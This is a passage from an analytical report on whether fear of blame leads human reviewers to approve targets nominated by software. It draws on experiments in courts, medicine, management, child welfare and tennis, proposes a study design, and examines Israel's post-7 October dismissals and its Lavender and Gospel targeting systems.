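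The first experiment used two representative samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Judges were blamed slightly more both when they followed the algorithm and when they overruled it, although the researchers had predicted that following it would reduce blame and only overruling it would increase blame. Compared with a judge who decided alone, a judge who overruled the algorithm received more blame by about 6% of the full scale, and a judge who followed it by about 9%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. Respondents blamed the algorithm if it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less.

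Even the 9% is less than one point out of ten, and it did not change whether respondents would vote for the judge. In a second experiment with 1,423 new respondents, neither following nor overruling the algorithm had a significant effect on blame.

Giving probation corresponds to rejecting a target, so a judge who overrules a recommendation of prison is like a reviewer who rejects a nominated target that proves real. The extra blame for overruling the recommendation was small in the first experiment and too small to detect in the second. But the judge never imprisons a harmless man in any version of the story, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a reviewer could escape blame for a wrongful strike by pointing to the machine.

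They do give a reason to doubt that this excuse would work. In the second experiment, respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment blamed the judge more for following the algorithm. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the effect that following the algorithm had on blame, though they warn that the estimate is not very robust.

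When the judge overruled the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted experts least. Most of the sample did not trust experts enough for overruling to increase blame. The difference matters for the military because a reviewer answers to senior officers, and a commander who asked for the targeting software probably trusts it more than the average American does.

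Experiments on medical liability have found that people blame a doctor more for an error if the doctor overruled a machine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. For the brain bleed, a little over half sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with nearly three-quarters when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. This extra blame disappeared when the jurors learned that half of the system's alarms were false.

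In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. The doctor faced less liability for accepting an AI system's advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the system recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's liability.

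The radiologist is probably a better comparison than the judge for most target reviews. A judge predicts what a person will do, and everyone knows that such predictions can fail. A brain bleed is already on the scan when the radiologist looks at it, just as a warehouse either does or does not contain rockets when a reviewer examines the footage. After an attack, it is easy to say that the system flagged the threat and the reviewer missed it. The experiment also suggests that including the system's false alarm rate in the file with the nomination could reduce that blame.

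All these studies ask outsiders such as jurors, not generals, how much blame they would assign. Reviewers may expect a different amount of blame. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told The New Yorker that he would be unlikely to go against an AI system's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of potential liability. If reviewers think the same way, the public's actual leniency would not change what they approve.

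### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides the best field evidence that people may follow algorithms to avoid blame. An algorithm that recommends an action usually also provides information, so a judge who follows it may be responding to the information rather than avoiding blame. Kentucky introduced the information and the recommendations at different times, which allowed Albright to separate their effects.

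Judges in Kentucky decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. By the spring of 2011, a scoring system already rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. In June, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law didn't change how the score was calculated, so it should not have changed judges' decisions if they used the algorithm only for information.

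Judges became much more lenient after the law. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) reports that about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges set no money bail in only 32% of those. Afterward, lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 50% relative to the high-risk cases, which received no recommendation.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Leniency was recommended for a score of 13 but not for 14. The label the judge sees also changes at that line, from "moderate" to "high", so she measured how much the gap between the two groups grew after the law.

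The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some might have ignored before, so Albright had to separate the effect of this requirement from that of the recommendation. She estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff.

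As a further check, she looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the rating gave the judge almost no new information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a recommendation changes decisions apart from the information it carries. It is weaker evidence about blame, because Albright did not measure what judges feared but inferred it from the structure of the decision. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

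Judges may also have thought that elected legislators had the right to set bail policy, or may have wanted to avoid the trouble of departing from its advice, which they would face every time, even if no error followed. Either motive would produce the same numbers as a fear of blame.

The effect may also fade. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers’ Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, describe earlier work by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who found that Kentucky's increase in releases almost disappeared within a few years as judges returned to their old habits. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that risk-score reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. These findings do not contradict Albright, whose data end in 2013 and concern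 bail conditions rather than time in jail. But a similar study of targeting should run for years, and its designers should expect some reviewers to ignore the algorithm.

Two other studies that Albright cites fit her result. Hausman found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, although the software's risk predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations that were mistakenly high or low still affected sentences. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) adds that the judges tended to accept these mistaken recommendations when they were too lenient for violent offenses, but to discount them when they were too harsh, which is the opposite of what a judge who cared only about escaping blame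 for a released offender would have done.

The Kentucky recommendation pushed judges toward release, so its closest military parallel would be software that recommends against striking a target. Machine nominations push reviewers toward a strike instead. If Albright is right about blame, a recommendation against a strike would make it easier for a reviewer to reject a doubtful target, because some of the blame for a missed threat would fall on the software.

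### Managers who could blame an adviser

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, directly varied the possibility of shifting blame. They recruited managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who controlled a budget and supervised at least one person. Of the 225 who took part, 143 passed the comprehension questions.

Each manager played the head of a business that makes walking aids and had to forecast next year's sales. An adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI system, supplied a forecast that the manager could change. This forecast was deliberately bad, based on a method that does not suit growing sales. Managers whose final figure was off by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters, and learned that the board would question their competence. In half the conditions, managers who left the advice unchanged did not have to justify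 their forecast, however wrong it was.

The percentages are the average change managers made to the bad forecast:

| Adviser | Manager can't shift blame | Manager can shift blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% (43 managers) | 2.76% (23 managers) |
| AI system | 5.18% (44 managers) | 5.99% (33 managers) |

Managers corrected a human expert's forecast about half as much when they could blame the expert, but corrected an AI system's forecast slightly more when they could blame the system. The regression supports the effect for the human adviser fairly well (p = 0.008), but supports the difference between the human and the AI only weakly (p = 0.059). One group had just 23 members, and the comprehension questions may have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

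Aschauer and colleagues favor the explanation that managers doubt a boss will accept a machine as a scapegoat. Some managers may instead have wanted to avoid writing, but Aschauer and colleagues argue that laziness would have affected responses to both advisers equally. This is reasonable if the difference between the human and the AI is real. Managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI system corrected it less, by 4.48% against 6.85% for the others, so the reluctance to blame a machine may weaken as software becomes more conversational.

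The researchers acknowledge that the penalty was trivial compared with losing a command, and participants could earn at most €1.92. The experiment also protected participants who followed advice but added no punishment for rejecting it. Applied to targeting, it tests the discount for an error made with the machine, but not the added penalty for turning down a target that proves real. That discount had almost no effect on the threshold in the worked example.

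An older finding they cite, from Fildes and Goodwin, may be more relevant to daily work. Forecasters changed a statistical forecast less often, and by less, when they had to explain each change in writing. This is some evidence that having to justify a rejection could push reviewers toward approval, even if no one is disciplined.

What colleagues do may also affect the reviewer's decision. In *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), British participants imagined being new employees who had taken help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst on a report that then disappointed a client. They expected to feel more regret if their choice of helper went against what others at the firm usually did. Whether they had observed colleagues or a superior made little difference. The experiment concerned the choice of whom to consult, not whether to follow the advice, but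 a reviewer in a unit where everyone accepts the nominations might similarly expect to regret being the only one to reject them.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

People with good reason to fear a missed threat sometimes overrule a machine. Screeners on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. The software marks the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to close one.

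The county later discovered that a fault had been giving some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores shown at the time and the screeners' decisions. The errors were accidental, and the researchers say it would have been unethical to show screeners false scores deliberately in a randomized field trial.

The tool changed which cases screeners sent to investigation. Before it arrived, they sent 58% of those that would later have counted as mandatory, and afterward they sent 71%. But they did not follow it blindly. They sent 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

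The result is clearer for scores that were too low. Among families shown with a middling score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Screeners mostly corrected scores that were too low but did much less to correct scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

The screeners corrected low scores more readily than high ones, as people who feared missed threats would. A missed threat leaves a child in danger, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary visit to a family. A simpler explanation is that the screeners may have noticed what the software had left out. Its main fault turned parts of a family's record into zeros in the calculation, but the screeners could still look up the real record and hear what the caller said.

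De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had this independent access and had learned the job before the software existed. At Minab, the official database could not provide an independent check because it contained the same outdated entry as Maven.

Needing a supervisor's approval makes overruling the machine more work, but it also gives the screener someone to share the blame with if a child is later hurt. A reviewer who rejects a target alone, under a logged name, has no one to share it with. So the study is good evidence that professionals can overrule a bad score even when doing so takes extra work, but weaker evidence of what they would do if they alone would answer for a mistake.

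In their own experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found that people obey algorithms less than critics fear. Their 1,509 participants made decisions about the employment of Dutch schoolteachers. When other evidence contradicted the advice, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But they followed predictions of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype. This suggests that a reviewer might question most nominations but accept those that match an existing suspicion, which would be a serious problem where any man of fighting age looks suspicious.

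### Cadets and aircraft

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues is much closer to targeting in its subjects and its task. The course director invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 took part in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had completed the same task in 2022.

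Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the picture was often hidden. After they answered, an AI system or a human analyst offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants learned that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others learned that testing was still under way.

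The main results come from the easier trials, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice, share of these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |

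The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets show less automation bias, and that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

The second conclusion is doubtful. The AI was right in about half of the 516 cadet trials, or roughly 258. If the cadets rejected good advice in 229 of these (44.4% of all trials), their first answer must have been wrong almost nine times out of ten. Yet they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. The count therefore probably includes many trials in which the cadet was right from the start, the AI gave the same answer, and the cadet kept it. Those cadets did not reject advice, so the 44.4% figure is not good evidence that reviewers resist machines.

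The same problem would make both groups look less prone to following wrong advice than they are, because someone whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to give up. The public made more mistakes in practice, so the correction would probably be larger for them, and the cadets would still have an advantage.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when its testing was described as incomplete (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but a reviewer who hears that a system is well tested may also accept an error that the tests did not cover.

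West Point's training may explain the difference between the groups, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The two surveys also took place three years apart, one before most people had used a chatbot and one after. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers, who are more like the people who review targets.

Even a perfect version of this experiment could not test whether unequal blame pushes reviewers toward approval, because the cadets faced no consequence for a wrong answer. They received bonus points worth 0.1% of the course for finishing the survey, however badly they did. The analysis also combines the two kinds of mistake, taking a friendly aircraft for an enemy and taking an enemy for a friend. The results describe how far cadets trust a machine when they have no reason to protect themselves. A cadet who correctly ignores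 bad advice in a survey might still follow it as a captain if the last captain to ignore the system lost his post.

### What happens when errors have a cost

Studies that do attach consequences to errors show that it matters what people have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had participants fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite the result as relevant to experts whose decisions are highly visible. The result counts against the simplest version of the argument about reviewers, that more fear of blame always makes people follow the machine more. If both kinds of error bring the same scrutiny, fear may make people check the machine's output.

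Tennis shows what can happen when one mistake is worse for the person deciding than another. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog and colleagues, 2024) compares professional umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can publicly overrule them. It found that umpires made fewer mistakes overall but began to call more balls in, so they wrongly called fewer balls out and more balls in. The paper estimates that umpires now gave 37% more weight to the mistake of calling a good ball out.

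The umpires were experienced professionals doing their real job, and the balance of their decisions shifted when the embarrassment attached to one error changed. If reviewers put 37% more weight on missed threats, a threshold of 0.80 would fall to about 0.74. But an umpire learns of a mistake within seconds, in front of a crowd, so the comparison fits decisions about a truck approaching a gate better than decisions about a warehouse.

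### A direct test

A proper experiment would use analysts, targeting officers, military lawyers and commanders who review targets for a living. They would review the kind of files they normally see, with footage, intercepts and maps. The files could come from exercises or from old cases where the truth is now known, so that no real strike depends on the answers. Participants would approve each target, reject it or hold it for more evidence.

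The researchers would assign participants at random to one of four groups, and tell them beforehand what would follow an error:

| Group | What follows an error |
|---|---|
| No review | Nothing |
| Missed threats only | The participant must explain each missed threat to a senior officer |
| Wrongful strikes only | The participant must explain each wrongful strike to a senior officer |
| Both | The participant must explain both errors to a senior officer |

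Reprimanding officers for an imaginary strike would be unfair, but most would want to avoid a half-hour interview with a general who has read the file. The interviews would have to take place as announced.

Within each group, the same file would sometimes include a machine nomination and sometimes not. Some participants would know that the system records the name of anyone who rejects a nomination. If blame depends on the recommendation, rejections should fall most among participants who expect to be held responsible for missed threats and know their names will be recorded.

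The researchers should also ask participants, before they decide, how likely the target is to be a real threat. They need this to tell whether reviewers follow a nomination because they believe it or because they fear blame. If reviewers treat the nomination as information, their stated probabilities should rise, whereas fear of blame should leave those unchanged but lead reviewers to approve targets at lower probabilities than before. Albright had to infer this distinction from the wording and timing of a law. Some reviewers may adjust their estimates to match the decision they want to make, so it would help to have a second group estimate the probabilities without deciding anything.

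A questionnaire at the start could ask reviewers how likely they think each kind of error is to hurt a career in their own unit. If they already believe that missed threats are the greater danger to a career, the group with no review may behave much like the group that answers for missed threats.

The experiment would need many reviewers to detect a modest effect. Suppose the files' probabilities are evenly spread and blame lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.73. Approvals would then rise from 20% to 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, the experiment would need about 570 independent decisions per group. But decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar, which raises the number needed. If each reviewer judges 40 files and a tenth of the variation in decisions comes from differences between reviewers, the experiment needs about 70 reviewers per group, or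 280 in all. A fall to 0.53 would raise approvals to 47%, which a much smaller experiment could detect.

A clear effect under such mild consequences would be strong evidence, since a damaged career is worse than an awkward interview. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the interview may be too weak to matter, or participants who know that nobody will die may behave differently from people with a real target on the screen.

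Armed forces could check the result against real decisions, much as Albright used Kentucky's law. If a targeting system starts recording who rejects nominations, and some units receive the update months before others, researchers with access to the logs could compare approvals in the two groups before and after. They would need to know that nothing else about the software, the commanders or the enemy changed at the same time, which would be hard to establish in a war.

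## Israel after 7 October 2023: dismissals and machine-generated targets

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages. Many senior officers of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) lost their careers over the attack. In the war that followed, the IDF used software to nominate targets on a very large scale. No American case combines a missed attack, punishment for it and machine-nominated targets, so Israel is a good place to examine whether fear of blame pushes reviewers to approve targets.

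### Who lost a post over the attack

Most of the generals resigned before anyone dismissed them. Major General Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, was the first to resign, in April 2024. He wrote in a letter that his directorate "did not live up to the task we were entrusted with" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, who commanded the Gaza Division, resigned later that year. In January 2025 the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, and the head of Southern Command, Major General Yaron Finkelman, announced their resignations (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*).

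Halevi's successor, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, asked a team led by retired general Sami Turgeman to check the military's own inquiries. According to JNS's *IDF chief takes first step toward holding brass accountable for Oct. 7*, the team assessed 25 of them and rejected five. Vanguard's *Israeli military sacks several generals over October 7 attack* (2025) reports that the team found a "long-standing systemic and organisational failure" and said intelligence staff did not raise the alarm although the military had "exceptional, high-quality information". The team also criticized the decisions commanders made the night before the attack.

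Zamir announced his measures on 23 November 2025. Ynet's *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7* lists these among others:

| Officer | Post on 7 October 2023 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Maj. Gen. Aharon Haliva | Head of military intelligence | Dismissal from the reserves |
| Maj. Gen. Yaron Finkelman | Head of Southern Command | End of service, removal from the reserves |
| Maj. Gen. Oded Basyuk | Head of the Operations Directorate | Removal from the reserves |
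| Brig. Gen. Yossi Sariel | Commander of Unit 8200, which collects signals intelligence | Dismissal from the reserves |
| Maj. Gen. Shlomi Binder | Head of the Operations Division | Reprimand |
| Maj. Gen. Tomer Bar | Commander of the air force | Reprimand |
| Vice Adm. David Saar Salama | Commander of the navy | Reprimand |
| Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror | Intelligence officer of the Gaza Division | Dismissal from the military |

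Most of these measures were less severe than they sound. The Media Line's *IDF Chief Removes, Censures Senior Commanders in October 7 Accountability Review* called the step "largely symbolic" because several of the officers had already resigned. Losing reserve duty has very little effect on a retired general. Binder had been promoted to head of military intelligence since the attack, and Zamir let him finish his term.

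The resignations were the heavier penalty. Within sixteen months of the attack, the chief of staff and the heads of military intelligence, Southern Command and the Gaza Division had all resigned or announced that they would. None of the American inquiries into missed attacks had consequences that high up. But Hamas killed about 70 times as many people as the bombers of the USS Cole, so the resignations are much better evidence of what may happen in a military after a national catastrophe than of what happens to an officer who misses an ordinary threat.

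### The officer who called a warning imaginary

Amidror's case is the nearest thing in either country to formal punishment for rejecting a target, because he rejected a specific warning in writing.

A noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom the military identifies only as V., studied Hamas's training exercises and warned several officers by email that Hamas had practiced "Jericho Wall", its plan for invading Israel, and could carry it out on command. Weeks before Hamas did so, Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, replied that "the described scenario is completely imaginary" (Fabian, *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer*).

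Amidror served out his term in the Gaza Division and moved to a unit that analyzes imagery before Zamir ordered his dismissal, two years after the attack. He fought it, but a court ruled in June 2026 that the process was lawful, and the dismissal took effect on 17 September (Ben Kimon, 2026, *IDF formally dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over failures preceding Oct. 7*). In October Zamir gave V. a certificate of appreciation and praised her "intellectual courage" (JNS, 2026, *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military*).

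In court papers described in Ynet's *'Targeted killing'*, Amidror says that he had ordered the analysis of the exercises himself, and that the email exchange took place before V. had circulated her full findings. In another message he told her there seemed to be "quite a lot of gold here to mine". He also arranged a meeting to challenge the prevailing view of Hamas, but Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* points out that he did not invite V. and scheduled it for after the holidays. The attack came before the meeting could take place.

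He also claims to be the only commander "paying a real price", because he stands to lose pension rights that the others kept. He says officers in comparable positions have stayed in the military or been promoted.

If that is true, his case looks a lot like recommendation-dependent blame. Much of Israeli intelligence shared his view of Hamas, but he had received a colleague's warning and rejected it by email. The email tied the rejection to his name, just as a targeting log might tie a decision to a reviewer.

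The comparison is imperfect because the state also accused him of professional errors on the night of the attack and said he bore command responsibility for his branch's failure to warn. The military has not released the deputy chief of staff's opinion, which was part of the basis for the dismissal, so outsiders can't tell how much the email contributed to the decision.

Like the commander who ordered a fence at Manda Bay, Amidror also could have acted without putting civilians at risk, by briefing the division commander or pressing for a higher alert. The state faulted him for how he worked, especially for not seeking out opposing views. Under the same standard, a reviewer would have to listen to a colleague who doubted a strike. An Israeli analyst may still draw the cruder lesson that one officer lost his career for calling a threat imaginary while another got a certificate for insisting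 that it was real.

### Punishment for killing the wrong people in Gaza

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American aid group, and killed seven of its workers. Four days later the military announced that it had dismissed two officers. The announcement came more than two weeks before Haliva became the first senior officer to resign over 7 October.

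A colonel approved the attack on the aid workers' convoy because a major, watching grainy drone footage, thought someone in it was armed, according to Nezavisen Vesnik's *Израелската војска отпушти двајца високи офицери за убиството на хуманитарците*, a Macedonian version of an Associated Press report. The military found that there was not enough evidence to attack the cars and that the second and third strikes broke its procedures. It dismissed the colonel and the major and reprimanded the commanders of the brigade, the division and Southern Command, according to Babel's *ЦАХАЛ звільнив двох офіцерів, які допустили удар по волонтерах у Газі*, a Ukrainian report.

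Militaries rarely trace a wrongful strike to the people who approved it, but the Israeli military did so here in less than a week. Individuals can therefore sometimes be blamed for a bad strike, despite the usual defense that it results from too many small failures to blame anyone.

Finkelman headed Southern Command at the time, so the same general answered for both kinds of error. He received a reprimand for the strike but kept his post, then resigned nine months later over 7 October. The two cases would be nearly ideal to compare, except that the strike killed seven people and the 7 October attack killed about 1,200.

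In the second case, Israeli soldiers lying in ambush in Rafah fired on a fire truck, ambulances and a United Nations vehicle before dawn on 23 March 2025, killing 15 people. The military first said the vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals, but retracted this after phone footage showed their lights flashing (Frankel and Magdy, 2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*). It then removed the deputy commander of a reconnaissance unit, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report, and put a critical note in a brigade commander's file. The soldiers had fired at vehicles in front of them, with no nominated target to review.

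In August 2026 military prosecutors ordered a criminal investigation of the Rafah killings but not of the World Central Kitchen strike. Ynet's *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings* reports that they accepted there had been failures in the strike but did not consider them criminal. They reasoned that the aid group had hired armed guards without telling the military, and that personnel had tried for half an hour to reach the group before the attack.

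Most incidents get much less attention. Yesh Din, an Israeli human rights group, and Action on Armed Violence, a conflict monitor in London, have tallied the outcomes of these incidents.

| Count | Incidents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yesh Din, Gaza, nearly a decade before October 2023 | 664 sent to the military's fact-finding body | 41 criminal investigations, 1 conviction |
| Yesh Din, Gaza, since October 2023 | At least 1,456 sent to the same body by July 2024 | About 150 assessments finished by August 2026, 4 criminal investigations |
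| Action on Armed Violence, Gaza and the West Bank, October 2023 to mid-2025 | 52 that the military publicly said it would investigate | 46 closed without finding fault or still unresolved |

The Yesh Din figures come from *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended*, an article in +972 Magazine by a Yesh Din staff member. The article is openly hostile to the military, but its figure of about 150 assessments is the military's own. Yesh Din knows of two earlier criminal investigations into troops' conduct in Gaza that followed a fact-finding assessment, and of at least 72 that began without one. This corrects Frankel and Magdy, who call the August decisions the first such investigations.

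Most of those 72 probably concern detainees and looting. The only two convictions since October 2023 for harming Palestinians were for abusing detainees and for looting, so no court is publicly known to have convicted anyone over a strike.

Newspapers simplified the other count. The 46 cases include unresolved ones, as Osman's *Israel closes 8 in 9 war crime allegations without charges* makes clear, but the Independent's headline, *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says*, suggests that they are finished. One unresolved case is the airstrike that killed 45 people in a tent camp in Rafah in May 2024, according to AURDIP's *Israel closes 88% of cases of alleged war crimes or abuse*. Still, an inquiry that never ends reassures a reviewer almost as much as an acquittal does.

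These figures mostly concern possible crimes, so they can miss reprimands that the military never announced. Even so, Israel's conduct is better evidence than the American record that a military punishes missed threats more than wrongful strikes. The attack of 7 October ended the careers of several generals, but no general is publicly known to have lost a post over a strike in Gaza. The exceptions among lower-ranking officers fit the American pattern, in which a powerful complainant or undeniable proof seems to matter more than the number of dead. Six of the seven World Central Kitchen workers were foreigners, most of them from countries that Israel relies on, and the Rafah medics had left a video.

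### Lavender and Gospel

The IDF has two systems for generating targets in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites to bomb, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The Conversation mentions a third program, Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when a marked person goes home.

Of the first two systems, Gospel became public earlier. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the new system produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. Someone was evidently still choosing among the targets then, though the military may also have lacked the time or aircraft to attack them all.

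Most of the public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024) reports in *'Lavender'* that the system marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. After that, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

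One officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" checking each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). Another, identified as B., spoke of "just a few seconds" (quoted in Common Dreams). Abraham's sources also said that the military accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one low-ranking fighter, and that on several occasions it accepted more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

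The military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarized the military's position as being that the software's output was only advisory and humans made the key decisions. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision, so the disagreement is mostly about how carefully people checked.

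Kahn and colleagues, whose West Point experiment found little automation bias among cadets, think the first reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. They cite a Washington Post article from late 2024 and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. But they say this in a footnote and do not discuss the evidence, so it casts some doubt on the 20-second figure but does not refute it.

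Both accounts could be partly right. If commanders decided that a score corresponding to 90% certainty was good enough, an officer would have little to do except look for obvious mistakes, which might well take seconds. The approval threshold would be low because a commander had set it there. The officer's fear of blame would add little, since 90% certainty already passes the strictest threshold in the worked example.

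### Fear of blame and the other explanations

Several officers who used the systems have explained their reasons. One told Abraham that they lowered the required score on days when too few people exceeded it, while superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. The Guardian, which had access to the same interviews, quoted an officer who trusted the statistics more than he trusted a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He said everyone there had lost people on 7 October.

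These statements are about pressure, permission and grief, and none mentions fear of blame for another missed attack. Other officers may have said something different, and people describing their own conduct to a reporter may prefer to talk about their superiors' orders.

A source in an earlier +972 article about Gospel, published in November 2023, came closer. He felt that senior officers knew they had failed on 7 October and wanted to rescue their reputations by giving the public an image of victory. That motive is based on blame, but for the attack that had already happened, and it is one person's guess about what others were thinking.

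A reviewer who says he was afraid of missing another attack may have feared the deaths it would cause rather than punishment. After 7 October, an Israeli officer had good reason to think that a missed threat could kill many people, and that concern alone lowers the threshold for approving a target. To be evidence that he feared punishment, his statement would have to mention something like an inquiry, the loss of his post or an angry general.

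Approval data could separate these motives better than interviews:

| Explanation for quick approval | Pattern to expect if it is right | Pattern to expect from fear of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from above | All reviewers under the order approve more | Reviewers approve more if someone could trace a rejection to them |
| Target quotas | The threshold falls when the list is short and rises when it is full | The threshold does not depend on the length of the list |
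| Loosened rules | Approvals jump when the rules change | Approvals jump when a colleague is punished for a missed threat |
| Revenge | Bereaved reviewers approve most, even if the target poses no near danger | Reviewers approve most when an attack could soon follow |
| Time pressure | Reviewers turn down more doubtful targets when they have longer | Doubtful targets still get approved on quiet days |
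| Automation bias | Reviewers believe the nominations | Reviewers have doubts and approve anyway |

The officer's account of attacking at a lower score when names ran short fits the quota explanation very well. If fear of blame had determined the threshold, a shortage of names would have been no reason to lower it. He is one anonymous witness, but the other explanations don't easily account for the pattern he describes.

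Good evidence also supports loosened rules and orders from above as an explanation. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October, during the attack and before anyone had been punished. The order let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of fighters and sites that had not been a priority before, and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that its conduct was lawful.

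However, loosened rules and unequal blame are hard to separate completely. If the rules allow an officer to kill 15 bystanders along with a low-ranking fighter, those deaths no longer count as an error, and nobody will discipline him for them. A permissive order therefore reduces the blame he can expect for approving a strike, and can leave blame for a missed threat as the only kind he has to worry about.

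The role of revenge is harder to assess. Grief was widespread, but the officer who said the machine made it easier was contrasting the machine with soldiers who acted on their feelings. Time pressure and automation bias could both explain the 20-second checks. The sample in which 90% of names were correct gave officers some reason to trust Lavender, though perhaps not to skip the evidence on a person whose whole family might die with him.

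The kind of target is also evidence against fear of blame as an explanation for the strikes. A low-ranking fighter at home with his family is not about to attack anyone, and hardly anyone could have traced a later attack to the officer who spared one of 37,000 people. Officers should therefore have expected almost no blame for sparing the targets they reportedly approved fastest. Fear of blame could have mattered more in the World Central Kitchen strike, where the officers thought they were watching gunmen drive away.

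Timing is another problem. Abraham's sources described the first weeks of the war, about six months before the first general resigned. They could have expected punishment, since Haliva had publicly accepted blame soon after the attack, but they had not seen any. Amidror's dismissal, the firmest example of someone being punished for rejecting a warning, came only after a ceasefire in October 2025 had reduced the bombing. It can't have influenced approvals in 2023, though it may influence them in Israel's next war.

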